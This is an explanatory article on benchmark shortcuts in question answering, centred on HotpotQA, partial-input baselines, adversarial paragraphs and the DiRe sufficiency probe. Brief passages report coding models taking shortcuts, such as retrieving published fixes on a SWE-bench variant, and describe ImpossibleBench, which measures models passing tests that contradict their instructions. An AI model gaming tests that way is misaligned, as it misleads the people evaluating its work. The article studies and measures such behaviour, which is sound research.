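# Rewriting Benchmarks and Adding Adversarial Examples: Two Ways to Remove Shortcuts

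## What is a benchmark shortcut, and what are the two ways to remove one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models on some ability, such as answering questions about a text. A benchmark has a shortcut when a model can get items right without that ability. The score then overstates what the model can do, and researchers can't tell this from the score alone. The two main ways to remove a shortcut are to rewrite the benchmark so that the shortcut no longer earns points and to add examples on which it gives a wrong answer.

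HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One of its football questions, which contains a typical shortcut, asks what "the father of Kasper Schmeichel" was "voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992". The IFFHS is the International Federation of Football History and Statistics. The model receives ten paragraphs with the question. One describes Kasper Schmeichel, a Danish footballer, and names his father, Peter. Another describes Peter Schmeichel and mentions that the IFFHS voted him World's Best Goalkeeper in 1992. A reader can answer the question by combining these two paragraphs.

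But Jiang and Bansal (2019) pointed out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that no joining is necessary. A model can find the one sentence that contains "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" and return the title in it, without working out who Kasper's father is. No other paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992. In a workshop talk, *Interpretability and Robustness for Multi-Hop QA*, Bansal (2019) showed two of the paragraphs that come close. The one on Pelé mentions an IFFHS vote in 1999, and the one on the handball goalkeeper Kasper Hvidt mentions an award from 2009 but not the IFFHS.

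The shortcut here is word matching, which gets the right answer without using the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The artefact is the regularity in the data that makes the shortcut work, which here is that only one paragraph fits the last few words of the question. A dataset can contain an artefact that a particular model doesn't use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction between "shortcut opportunities" in the data and the decision rule a model learns. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. A simple fully connected network learns the corners and ignores the shapes. A convolutional network, whose design makes it insensitive to position,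 could not have learned that shortcut from the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also explain that ordinary testing misses the problem because a rule based on corners and a rule based on shape get the same score when the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures.

Artefacts often come from how people collected the data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. Workers in a hurry tended to write contradictions by adding a negation. A simple text classifier that never saw the original sentence could pick the right label for 67% of the test items, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. The problem is in how the words are distributed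 across labels, not in any single item, so deleting the offending items may not fix it. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word "no" becomes a sign that the label is something else. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of dataset research, traces many shortcuts to artefacts of this kind.

Shortcuts remain a problem with better models. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes how differences in wording between true and false answers can let a model score above chance without reasoning on a test with two answer options. It proposes removing pairs with such differences from TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Coding benchmarks have different shortcuts, such as retrieving the published solution. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that three open models tried shortcuts in 61% to 90% of their attempts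 on a multilingual version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench.

### HotpotQA and its distractors

Researchers have compared the two remedies most directly on HotpotQA. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted multi-hop questions, which require joining facts from two or more texts. They collected 112,779 examples from crowd workers, who each saw a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. Those sentences are called the supporting facts, though later work often uses the term for the two whole paragraphs. About three quarters of the pairs came from articles joined by a hyperlink. These pairs led to "bridge" questions like the one about Schmeichel, where the reader must identify one thing (the father) to find out about another (the vote). The remaining pairs described similar things for the worker to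 compare, such as two rock bands.

In the benchmark's distractor setting, the model gets the two supporting paragraphs shuffled together with eight distractors, paragraphs not needed for the answer. Yang and colleagues picked the distractors automatically, by searching Wikipedia with the question as the query. They did this after the worker had written the question, and Jiang and Bansal trace the shortcut to that order. The worker could not check the question against distractors that had not been chosen yet. The search also finds paragraphs that share words with the question, but these may not contain a rival answer.

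Estimates of how many questions have the problem look contradictory at first. Yang and colleagues examined 100 questions from the development and test sets and judged that about 6% could be answered from one of the two paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal examined 50 bridge questions from the development set and found a shortcut in 26. The two counts measure different things. The sentence about Peter Schmeichel's vote does not establish that he is Kasper's father, so the question properly needs both paragraphs and need not fall within the 6%. It becomes guessable only because of the company the sentence keeps. (With a sample of 50, the share of bridge questions with a shortcut could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%.)

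Making the test harder did not remove the shortcut either. Yang and colleagues ran their own model on the multi-hop questions, moved the 60% that it answered correctly and confidently into the training data, and drew the development and test sets only from the rest. Jiang and Bansal found their 26 shortcuts among these remaining questions.

Answers receive two scores, both from 0 to 100. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer word for word. F1 gives partial credit for overlap by combining precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over all questions. The choice of score matters when studying shortcuts because F1 can give a wrong answer substantial credit. If the reference is "World's Best Goalkeeper"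 and a model answers "World's Best Defender", the answer scores 0 EM but 67 F1, since precision and recall are both 2/3. Jiang and Bansal report EM because the false answers in their experiments usually share words with the true ones. On the original test set, the 2018 baseline model reached 45 EM and 59 F1. Crowd workers scored 91 F1 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

### Both remedies on one question

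Dataset transformation is the systematic rewriting of a benchmark's items, labels or scoring so that a shortcut stops earning points. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) did this by removing a needed paragraph and asking whether the remaining context was sufficient to answer the question. If the paragraph on Kasper Schmeichel is removed, nothing connects him to Peter, so the correct response is that the context is insufficient. A model that matches words still finds the sentence about the 1992 vote, so it cannot detect that anything is missing. Its answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", earns no credit, because the scoring rule also requires a model to judge correctly which versions of the context are sufficient.

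Adversarial augmentation means adding examples built so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Jiang and Bansal kept the question and its answer but added a false paragraph to the context about "R. Kelly Schmeichel", a Danish footballer whom the IFFHS voted World's Best Defender in 1992. Word matching now yields two candidates and no way to choose between them. The question still has one correct answer, because the text doesn't say that this second Schmeichel is anyone's father. The baseline model, which had answered the original item correctly, changed its answer to World's Best Defender.

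Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, define multi-hop question answering as a function of a question q and a set of texts C. The function returns an answer a if some subset of C with at least two members entails that a answers q, and a special "unanswerable" symbol if there is no such subset. Under this definition, removing Kasper's paragraph changes the correct output from "World's Best Goalkeeper" to "unanswerable", while the output of word matching stays the same. Adding the false paragraph changes the output of word matching but not the correct output. In both cases word matching now gives a wrong answer, whereas on the original test set it gave the correct one.

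Rewriting a benchmark also requires existing annotations of which paragraphs are necessary. Adding adversarial examples requires a guess about what the shortcut is, because that guess determines what the false paragraph should contain.

Neither method works for some questions. Jiang and Bansal mention one that asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director. A single paragraph on *The Babadook* answers it by stating that the film was Kent's directorial debut and naming the producers. Adding a false paragraph can't remove this shortcut without contradicting the true paragraph. Rewriting is no better and arguably worse, because removing the other supporting paragraph would change the label to "insufficient" even though the remaining context is sufficient.

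### What changes, and what follows from the change

A remedy can change the training data, the test items or the scoring rule. Trivedi and colleagues changed all three by training and testing their models on rewritten questions and scoring the answers under a stricter rule.

Trivedi and colleagues call Jiang and Bansal's whole method adversarial augmentation. Jiang and Bansal themselves use two terms: adversarial evaluation, when the false paragraphs are in the test items, and adversarial training, when they are in the training data. The first shows whether a model had been relying on the shortcut, and the second shows whether it can learn to rely on it less. In 2019, Jiang and Bansal ran all four combinations of ordinary and adversarial training and evaluation, using a baseline model of the same design as that of Yang and colleagues. After ordinary training, the model scored 42.3 EM on the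 original development set and 26.7 on the version with false paragraphs. When they mixed adversarial examples into the training data, it scored 41.6 on the original set and 37.7 on the changed one.

These four scores also separate the effect of changing the test from the effect of changing the model. The score fell from 42.3 to 26.7 because the test items became less open to word matching, while the model was the same and relied on the shortcut as much as before. The score then rose from 26.7 to 37.7 because adversarial training changed the model. The original development set was still just as easy to solve by word matching, so anyone who looked only at that set would have concluded that the training had done nothing except lower the score by 0.8 points.

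Even the 11-point gain should be interpreted cautiously, because the false paragraphs in training and testing were made with the same method. In the 2019 talk, Bansal raised the concern that the training might have made the model robust to one kind of attack but left it vulnerable to others.

A claim that a method "reduces shortcuts" could be about the dataset or about a model, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. When a classifier does well on SNLI without reading half of each item, the finding concerns the dataset. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, likewise treats the success of such a probe as a reason to scrutinize the benchmark rather than the model. Trivedi and colleagues measure the two separately. Their dataset-level DiRe score measures how well a strong model can do on a dataset when trained to answer without connecting the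 supporting facts. Their model-level DiRe score measures how much of a given model's result can be obtained that way.

Researchers can check whether a model takes shortcuts by building test items that only a shortcut can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by changing the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so a model's pass rate measures how often it took a shortcut, and the ideal score is zero.

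A lower score alone is weak evidence that a shortcut has been removed. In HotpotQA's second setting, called full wiki, the system must find the relevant paragraphs in the whole of Wikipedia. The 2018 baseline fell from 59 F1 to 34 F1 in this setting. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the difficulty of retrieving the right paragraphs, which is separate from whether the model combines facts once it has them. Any rewrite that adds a new task or a stricter scoring rule raises the same doubt, and Trivedi and colleagues argue at length that their version of HotpotQA is "hard for the right reasons".

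High scores on rewritten items can mislead too. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied fact-checking benchmarks, where a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. They trained a model on data in which every "not enough" item had the same placeholder text in place of evidence. The model scored perfectly on test items of that kind, but it had only learned to spot the placeholder. It recognised none of 54 items whose evidence human annotators had confirmed was relevant but inconclusive. Training on related but inconclusive passages raised the figure to about 69%. The method used to make a context insufficient can therefore become a shortcut itself, though the rewritten HotpotQA looks closer to the harder kind of item, because it removes one needed paragraph out of ten and leaves plenty of related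 text.

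## How can a shortcut's effect on a score be measured?

The simplest way to measure a shortcut is to hide part of each test item and see how many items a model still gets right. A model trained and tested on such incomplete items is called a partial-input baseline. In the procedure described by *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), the researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and tests it on the reduced test items. If the remaining part should not be enough to give the answer, a score well above chance means the dataset contains an artefact. The SNLI classifier that never saw the original sentence was a partial-input baseline.

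In reading comprehension, a researcher can hide either the question or the passage from the model. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did both on five benchmarks. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a benchmark built from short artificial stories, a model that never saw the question still got more than half of the answers right. On another benchmark, with 20-sentence stories, a model given only the last sentence did about as well as one given all 20.

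For multi-hop questions, a model can be restricted to one paragraph at a time. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built such a model from BERT, a language model released in 2018. It reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies, one at a time. For each paragraph, it produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. The model can't find the name of Kasper Schmeichel's father in one paragraph and look for it in another, but it still reached 67 F1 on the development set, where the best systems that Min and colleagues list scored just under 70. When they cut each question to five words, starting at the question word, the model still scored 52.

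Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their model further, to one sentence at a time. It still located the answer for more than half of the questions in HotpotQA and in WikiHop, another multi-hop benchmark. They warn that this result may overstate what such a model could do on HotpotQA, because one sentence sometimes contains several plausible answers.

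To find out why one paragraph was so often enough, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were answerable because the distractors were weak. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal. In 26 more, part of the question was enough to identify the answer, and in 8 a single sentence contained all the information needed. The remaining 4 had faulty annotations. Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that ask, for example, which of two writers was born first.

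### What a baseline can and can't establish

A successful baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not whether a model with the whole input takes it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on SNLI in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained two copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The copy that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 70% of the labels right, and the copy that saw both got 91%. Srikanth and Rudinger then took items that a simple model could solve and rewrote the first sentence by hand to change the correct label. In one item, the second sentence is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original first sentence, she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the second. In the edited version, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the second sentence follows. A model that ignores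 the first sentence will keep giving the old label.

RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change but 42% on the sixth, from "might be true" to "follows", so Srikanth and Rudinger's description of its accuracy as consistently above 70% does not quite match their results. Still, the model clearly used the first sentence most of the time, even though its training data would have let it do fairly well without it. However, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and datasets, concludes that full-input models may still rely on cues in only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

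*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) separates the two questions in the same way. It studies models that read the record of an AI agent's run and judge where the run went wrong. Its test moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

A baseline's failure is also weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of SNLI that had one code word added to each sentence in a pair. Code word A in the first sentence and B in the second meant "follows", A and F meant "contradicts", and A and D meant "neither". They paired the other code words so that each one appeared equally often with all three labels. A model given only one sentence therefore learns nothing about the label from its code word, but a model given both can look up the label without understanding either sentence.

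They found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% when it saw only the second sentence and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the first, which means it solved 15% of the items that had looked free of the shortcut. A person can't judge from the noun "camera" whether "The young boy is crying" is true. But in the training data, people near a camera are usually smiling at it, and sentences about crying then contradict the picture.

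Current language models also complicate the measurement, because they may do well on partial input by using abilities that the test is supposed to measure. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions, and all 12 beat chance. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real ARC question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong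 one. A written explanation may not reflect how a model chose its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations only as soft evidence.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, looks for shortcuts by having three strong language models answer from the options alone, without seeing the question, and taking a majority vote. It also considers how the models reach their answers, which considerably changes the measured effect. Models scored much higher on items they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on items the toolkit flagged as having a shortcut.

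### The DiRe condition

Partial-input baselines require a specially restricted model. Trivedi and colleagues wanted a test that they could run on any multi-hop model, including one that reads all ten paragraphs together. Their minimum requirement for joining facts is that what the model finds in one supporting fact should affect how it selects or uses another. If the model can answer by handling the facts separately and combining the results at the end, it is doing disconnected reasoning (DiRe).

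The test for this is the DiRe condition. On the Schmeichel question, with a model that matches words, it works as follows.

1. Split the supporting facts into two groups, neither of them empty. This question has two supporting paragraphs, so Kasper's goes in one group and Peter's in the other.
2. Run the model on the context without the first group. Kasper's paragraph is missing, but the model still finds the 1992 vote and answers "World's Best Goalkeeper" with high confidence.
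3. Run the model again on the context without the second group. Peter's paragraph is now missing, so the model finds no good match and gives some other answer with low confidence.
4. Combine the two outputs in a trivial way, by keeping the answer with the higher confidence.
5. Compare the result with the reference answer. Here it is correct, so the model meets the DiRe condition on this question.

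The distractors stay in the context for both runs. Let C be the context and let F₁ and F₂ be the two groups of supporting facts. The model gives answer a₁ with confidence s(a₁) on C without F₂, and answer a₂ with confidence s(a₂) on C without F₁. The condition holds if the answer with the higher confidence is correct. When the metric is the F1 score, that answer can also earn partial credit.

Models tested on HotpotQA must also identify the supporting facts, and for this task the trivial combination is the union of the two outputs. If the model picks out Peter's paragraph in one run and Kasper's in the other, the union is the complete set of supporting facts, even though the model never had both paragraphs in the same run to connect them.

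More than two supporting facts can be split in several ways, and the test has to try them all. Suppose a question needs facts A, B and C, and a model properly uses A to find B but picks out C by matching words. If the split puts A and B on one side and C on the other, the model finds A and B in one run and C in the other, so the two runs together find all three facts. If the split separates A from B, the model can no longer find B, and a test that tried only this kind of split would wrongly suggest that the model had joined all three facts. Trivedi and colleagues therefore take the highest score over all splits, so that success on any one of them counts as disconnected reasoning.

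There are 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to split k facts into two groups. Each fact can go in either group, which gives 2^k arrangements. Swapping the groups gives the same split, so the number halves to 2^(k−1). One of these puts all the facts in one group and separates nothing, so it is subtracted. Two facts have one split, three have three and four have seven. HotpotQA questions have two supporting paragraphs, so each needs only one split.

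### One score for a model and one for a dataset

Trivedi and colleagues built a probe, a set of test items with the supporting facts split this way, and used it to compute the model-level and dataset-level DiRe scores.

To compute the model-level score, the researcher trains the model on the ordinary benchmark, then scores it on each original question and on the matching probe items. The researcher keeps the lower of the two scores for each question and averages the results. Here is an invented example with four questions.

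| Question | Original score | Probe score | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average, out of 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 |

The model scores 75 on the benchmark, and it can also get 50 of those points by disconnected reasoning. The other 25 come from question 2, which it answers correctly only when it has both supporting facts. Trivedi and colleagues attribute such points to joining facts. The researcher takes the lower score on each question because of cases like question 4, which the model got right with a fact missing but wrong with the full context. The model earned no benchmark points on that question, so none can be attributed to disconnected reasoning. If the researcher had used the probe average of 75 instead, question 4 would have offset question 2, and the model would have appeared never to join facts.

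For the dataset-level score, the researcher trains a strong model on some probe items and tests it on others, without comparing the result to the original score. A model with only ordinary training may have missed some of the dataset's shortcuts, and training on the probe gives it a chance to learn them.

### What the probe found on HotpotQA

In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to two models. One was XLNet, a 2019 language model that could read all ten paragraphs at once. The other was their own version of the original HotpotQA baseline, an older and much simpler recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time.

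XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on answers. By the probe's measure, only 17.5 of those points came from joining facts, and the model could also get the other 54.4 by disconnected reasoning. The recurrent baseline scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points from joining facts. So nearly all of XLNet's lead of about 12 points was on questions, or parts of answers, that it could also get right by disconnected reasoning. The result was similar on a stricter score that requires both the answer and the supporting paragraphs. XLNet led by 14 points overall, but by only 3 in the points attributed to joining facts.

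Neither model had been trained on contexts with a supporting paragraph missing, so a model might do badly on the probe just because the input was unfamiliar. The probe would then understate disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues therefore tested each model with no training on the probe, after fine-tuning (brief additional training) on 1% of it, and after fine-tuning on 5%. This brief fine-tuning, called inoculation, adapts a model to the new format without changing much else. The results barely differed across the three settings, and the reported figures are averages over them.

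Trivedi and colleagues also checked the probe on a model for which they knew the right result in advance. They trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, like the BERT model of Min and colleagues, and so cannot join facts from two paragraphs. If the probe works, nearly all of this model's score should count as disconnected reasoning. The model scored 67.4 F1 on the original questions and almost the same on the probe. This is good evidence that the probe detects disconnected reasoning when a model does no other kind. It would also be useful to test the probe on a model known to join facts every time, to see whether the probe ever counts connected reasoning as disconnected, but they had no such model.

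The dataset-level score for HotpotQA answers, again with XLNet, was 59.8 F1. Scores for naming the supporting facts were higher, at 91.2 for paragraphs and 75.7 for sentences, so asking a model to point to its evidence does little to rule out shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues describe these scores as an upper estimate of how far a model can get by disconnected reasoning. The answer score looks too low for that, however, since their own one-paragraph XLNet reached about 67 on the same probe. *MuSiQue* (2021), which introduces a later multi-hop dataset by the same four researchers, reports 68.8 for HotpotQA with a stronger model. It seems safer to read a dataset-level score as a minimum that a better model may exceed. With the stronger model, the answer score was 63.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop benchmark, and 37.8 on MuSiQue, which the researchers had filtered to remove questions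 open to disconnected reasoning.

Later researchers have run the probe on other HotpotQA models. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) tested XLNet again, along with BERT and two models, DFGN and HGN, that link the entities in different paragraphs in a graph. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023) tested FiD and SeqGraph, which are built on T5 and write out their answers word by word instead of marking them in the text. SeqGraph adds a graph of links between paragraphs to FiD. All figures below are F1 on answers.

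| Model and year of the test | Original score | Probe score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, 2020 | 71.9 | 54.4 | 17.5 |
| XLNet, 2022 | 76.2 | 50.3 | 25.9 |
| BERT, 2022 | 74.2 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| DFGN, 2022 | 71.7 | 44.5 | 27.2 |
| HGN, 2022 | 73.3 | 47.0 | 26.3 |
| FiD (large), 2023 | 79.4 | 53.5 | 25.9 |
| SeqGraph (base), 2023 | 77.6 | 44.7 | 32.9 |

The two rows for XLNet differ by more than 8 points in the last column. Guo and colleagues first selected the paragraphs most relevant to each question, and the 2020 experiment did not. This may explain much of the gap. The figure of 17.5 therefore applies only to one experimental set-up, and comparisons between models are more reliable within a single paper. The four models in the 2022 tests are almost level. DFGN and HGN were designed to connect paragraphs, but by the probe's measure they gain only about as many points from joining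 facts as plain BERT does. Ramesh and colleagues did find a difference with their own graph, but disconnected reasoning could still account for more than half of every original score in the table.

### How far the probe can be trusted

The probe shows that a model can get an answer by processing parts of the context separately, but not that the model did so when it had the full context. Trivedi and colleagues sometimes write as if it showed both, for instance when they say that XLNet achieves only 17.5 points through reasoning over several facts.

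Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and the students scored 87 F1. Other students, who saw only nine paragraphs because one of the two supporting ones was removed, scored 82. The second condition is close to the half of the DiRe probe that keeps the paragraph with the answer. By the probe's logic, most of the first group's score would count as disconnected reasoning, even though graduate students can join two facts. This suggests that most of these questions don't require joining facts. Similarly, when a model has a high model-level score, the benchmark gives little evidence either that the model joins facts or that it can't.

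This objection is weaker against the comparison between XLNet and the recurrent network. However XLNet answered the questions it could solve by using each fact separately, it gained few points on the questions where combining both facts made a difference. An argument from the HotpotQA scores that models had become better at joining facts would need gains on those questions.

The probe also can't detect some shortcuts, because it only tests for answers that a model can assemble from separate parts. If the code words from the SNLI experiment were placed in the two supporting paragraphs of a multi-hop question, a model would need both paragraphs to look up the answer, so the probe would count this as combining facts. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their condition covers only one way of failing to combine information properly, and that whether a model combines facts in a meaningful way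 is beyond its scope.

The probe also depends on annotations of the supporting facts. Many benchmarks don't have them, and those that do need them to be correct. The paragraph on *The Babadook* fully answers the question about Jennifer Kent's first film, but the annotators marked a second paragraph as necessary, so a model that correctly reads the first still meets the DiRe condition. Of the 100 bridge questions that Min and colleagues sorted, 8 were of this kind. The probe also assumes that the order of the facts doesn't matter. In a continuous text, deleting a passage could leave a visible gap, which a model might learn to look for. Trivedi and colleagues suggest replacing the passage in such cases.

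Finally, the probe penalises a model for using facts it has already learned. If a model has learned elsewhere that Peter Schmeichel is Kasper's father, it can answer by correctly connecting the two facts without Kasper's paragraph, but the probe counts this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues noted the problem in 2020, and it is more serious for today's large language models, which have usually been trained on Wikipedia.

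## How does rewriting a benchmark stop a shortcut from paying off?

A model that handles each supporting fact separately behaves much the same when one of them is missing. This doesn't lower its score on the original HotpotQA, because every context is supposed to contain all the supporting facts. Trivedi and colleagues changed the benchmark so that it would, by removing supporting facts from some contexts and giving credit only to models that detected that facts were missing.

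One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. No other paragraph gives a date for a country's independence, so a model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War began. It still answers "India" when the Cold War paragraph is removed. If it must also name two supporting facts, it replaces the missing one with the next best match, a fact about a different war that began in 1950. Comparing the dates would show that the two facts don't match and that the context doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, but a model that uses disconnected reasoning never compares them, so it has no basis for detecting that anything is missing.

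Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a sufficiency test, in which the model must judge whether the context contains everything needed to answer the question. The model must still give the answer and name the supporting facts.

### Three versions of each question

For a question with two supporting facts, the transformation produces a group of three items. They share the question but have different contexts. HotpotQA supplies ten paragraphs per question, so the Cold War question would become:

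1. Nine paragraphs, with the one on the Cold War missing. The correct label is "insufficient".
2. Nine paragraphs, with the one on India missing. The correct label is "insufficient".
3. Nine paragraphs, with both supporting paragraphs present and one random distractor missing. The correct label is "sufficient", and the correct answer is "India".

The rewrite removes a distractor paragraph from the complete context so that all three contexts have nine paragraphs. Otherwise the complete context would have ten and the others nine, and a model could get every label right by counting paragraphs.

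Length can be a serious problem in this kind of test. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built a sufficiency test from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with annotated evidence, by removing or replacing some of the evidence. A classifier using only length scored 1.21 times as high as the system they designed for the task, and one using only word overlap scored 1.41 times as high. They kept SciFact as a cautionary example and built their main benchmark from HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues match the number of paragraphs but not the number of words, so a weaker length cue could remain if supporting paragraphs tend to be longer or shorter than distractors.

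Each group has two insufficient contexts and one sufficient one, so a model trained on all of them would learn to favour "insufficient". Trivedi and colleagues dropped half of the insufficient items during training to balance the labels.

### How the group earns points

The grouped metric gives a model zero for the question if it gets any of the three labels wrong. If all three are right, the model receives its ordinary score on the complete context, such as the F1 of its answer. This is how four kinds of model would do on the Cold War question:

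| Model | Cold War paragraph missing | India paragraph missing | Complete context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "sufficient" | sufficient | sufficient | sufficient, "India" | 0 |
| Always says "insufficient" | insufficient | insufficient | insufficient | 0 |
| Looks only for a date of independence | sufficient | insufficient | sufficient, "India" | 0 |
| Compares the two dates | insufficient | insufficient | sufficient, "India" | 1 |

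The model that looks only for a date of independence gets the answer and two of the three labels right, but it still gets no credit.

Guessing the labels doesn't help much. A model that flips a coin for each label gets all three right one time in eight. Predicting "sufficient" a third of the time is slightly better, with a success rate of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 15%. Even when all three labels are right, the model's score still depends on its answer. A model with an answer score of 72 F1 would score about 9 if it flipped coins for the labels.

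*MuSiQue* includes a simple calculation of when a shortcut succeeds more often than reasoning. Suppose a model gets each reasoning step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. It then completes all k steps with probability at most pᵏ. A shortcut that goes straight to the last step succeeds with probability r, however many steps the question has. If p is 0.9, the probability of completing four steps is about 0.66, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time succeeds more often. The sufficiency test lowers r, because the shortcut must now produce the right labels too. The test also lowers the score of a model that does all the steps but misjudges a label. The transformation therefore favours reasoning only to the extent that connecting the facts makes the labels easier to get right.

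A high score on the transformed benchmark is evidence of connected reasoning, but not proof. Trivedi and colleagues say only that it "suggests" a model combines all the facts, because the model may behave differently on a partial context than on a complete one.

### Questions with more than two facts

With k supporting facts, the group contains one context for every combination of facts except the empty one. Each fact can be present or absent, so there are 2ᵏ − 1 contexts. Two facts give three contexts, three give seven and four give fifteen. Only one context in each group is sufficient.

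Matching the lengths takes more care here because some contexts lack one supporting fact and others lack several. The solution is to remove exactly k − 1 paragraphs from every context, where k is the number of supporting facts. If fewer than k − 1 of these paragraphs are supporting facts, the rest are distractors. Suppose a question has three supporting facts and 20 paragraphs. The complete context loses two distractors, a context missing one fact also loses one distractor, and a context missing two facts loses no distractors, so they all have 18 paragraphs. This works only if the original context contains at least k − 1 distractors.

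The metric becomes much stricter as k grows. A coin-flipping model passes a group of seven one time in 128, and a group of fifteen one time in 32,768. A model could score lower on four-fact questions just because it has more labels to get right, so scores for questions with different numbers of facts are hard to compare. HotpotQA avoids this because all its questions have two supporting paragraphs. *MuSiQue*, whose questions need two to four facts, uses only one insufficient context per question and scores the items in pairs. This keeps the groups the same size, but each question then tests only one way its evidence could be incomplete.

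### Testing the transformed benchmark for shortcuts

The sufficiency test could have its own shortcut. Suppose a model can recognise the Cold War paragraph and the India paragraph as relevant, each without reading the other. It can then label a context "sufficient" whenever it finds both, without comparing the dates. Trivedi and colleagues extended their DiRe probe to measure how well this shortcut works.

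The new probe has three contexts for each question, and none contains both supporting facts. For the Cold War question, one would contain the Cold War paragraph but not the one on India, another would do the reverse, and the third would contain neither. Each context has eight paragraphs. Those with one supporting fact also leave out the random distractor, again to keep the lengths equal.

The transformed benchmark's labels wouldn't work for the probe, because all three contexts are insufficient and a model could get a perfect score by labeling every context that way. The probe uses one label for contexts that contain one of the two supporting facts and another for contexts that contain neither. A model that gets all three labels right can detect each fact without the other, which is what it would need to pass the sufficiency test by disconnected reasoning. The researchers train the model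 on probe items so that it can learn the new labels.

A wrong label again means a score of zero. If all the labels are right, the rest of the scoring works as in the original probe, including for questions with more than two facts.

### What happened on HotpotQA

In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on each probe. The dataset-level DiRe score for answers fell from 59.8 F1 on the original HotpotQA to 40.7 on the transformed version. Scores for naming supporting paragraphs and sentences, alone and combined with the answer, also fell, with drops across all measures ranging from 12 to 26 points.

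The answer score drops 19 points, mainly because of wrong labels. The two probes score answers in almost the same way, and the main difference is that the new one gives zero when a label is wrong. The transformation lowered the score a model can get through disconnected reasoning, but XLNet still kept about two-thirds of its original score, so it could often detect the two facts separately.

The result was similar for the one-paragraph version of XLNet, whose answer score fell from 67.4 F1 on the original questions to 44.1 on the transformed ones. It had no way to judge the context as a whole, so the researchers had it label the context "sufficient" if it classified at least two paragraphs as supporting. This rule works because every HotpotQA question has exactly two supporting paragraphs, and it let a model that can't combine facts keep 65% of its score. The 44.1 is also higher than the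 dataset-level score of 40.7, which is another reason to treat dataset-level scores as minimums.

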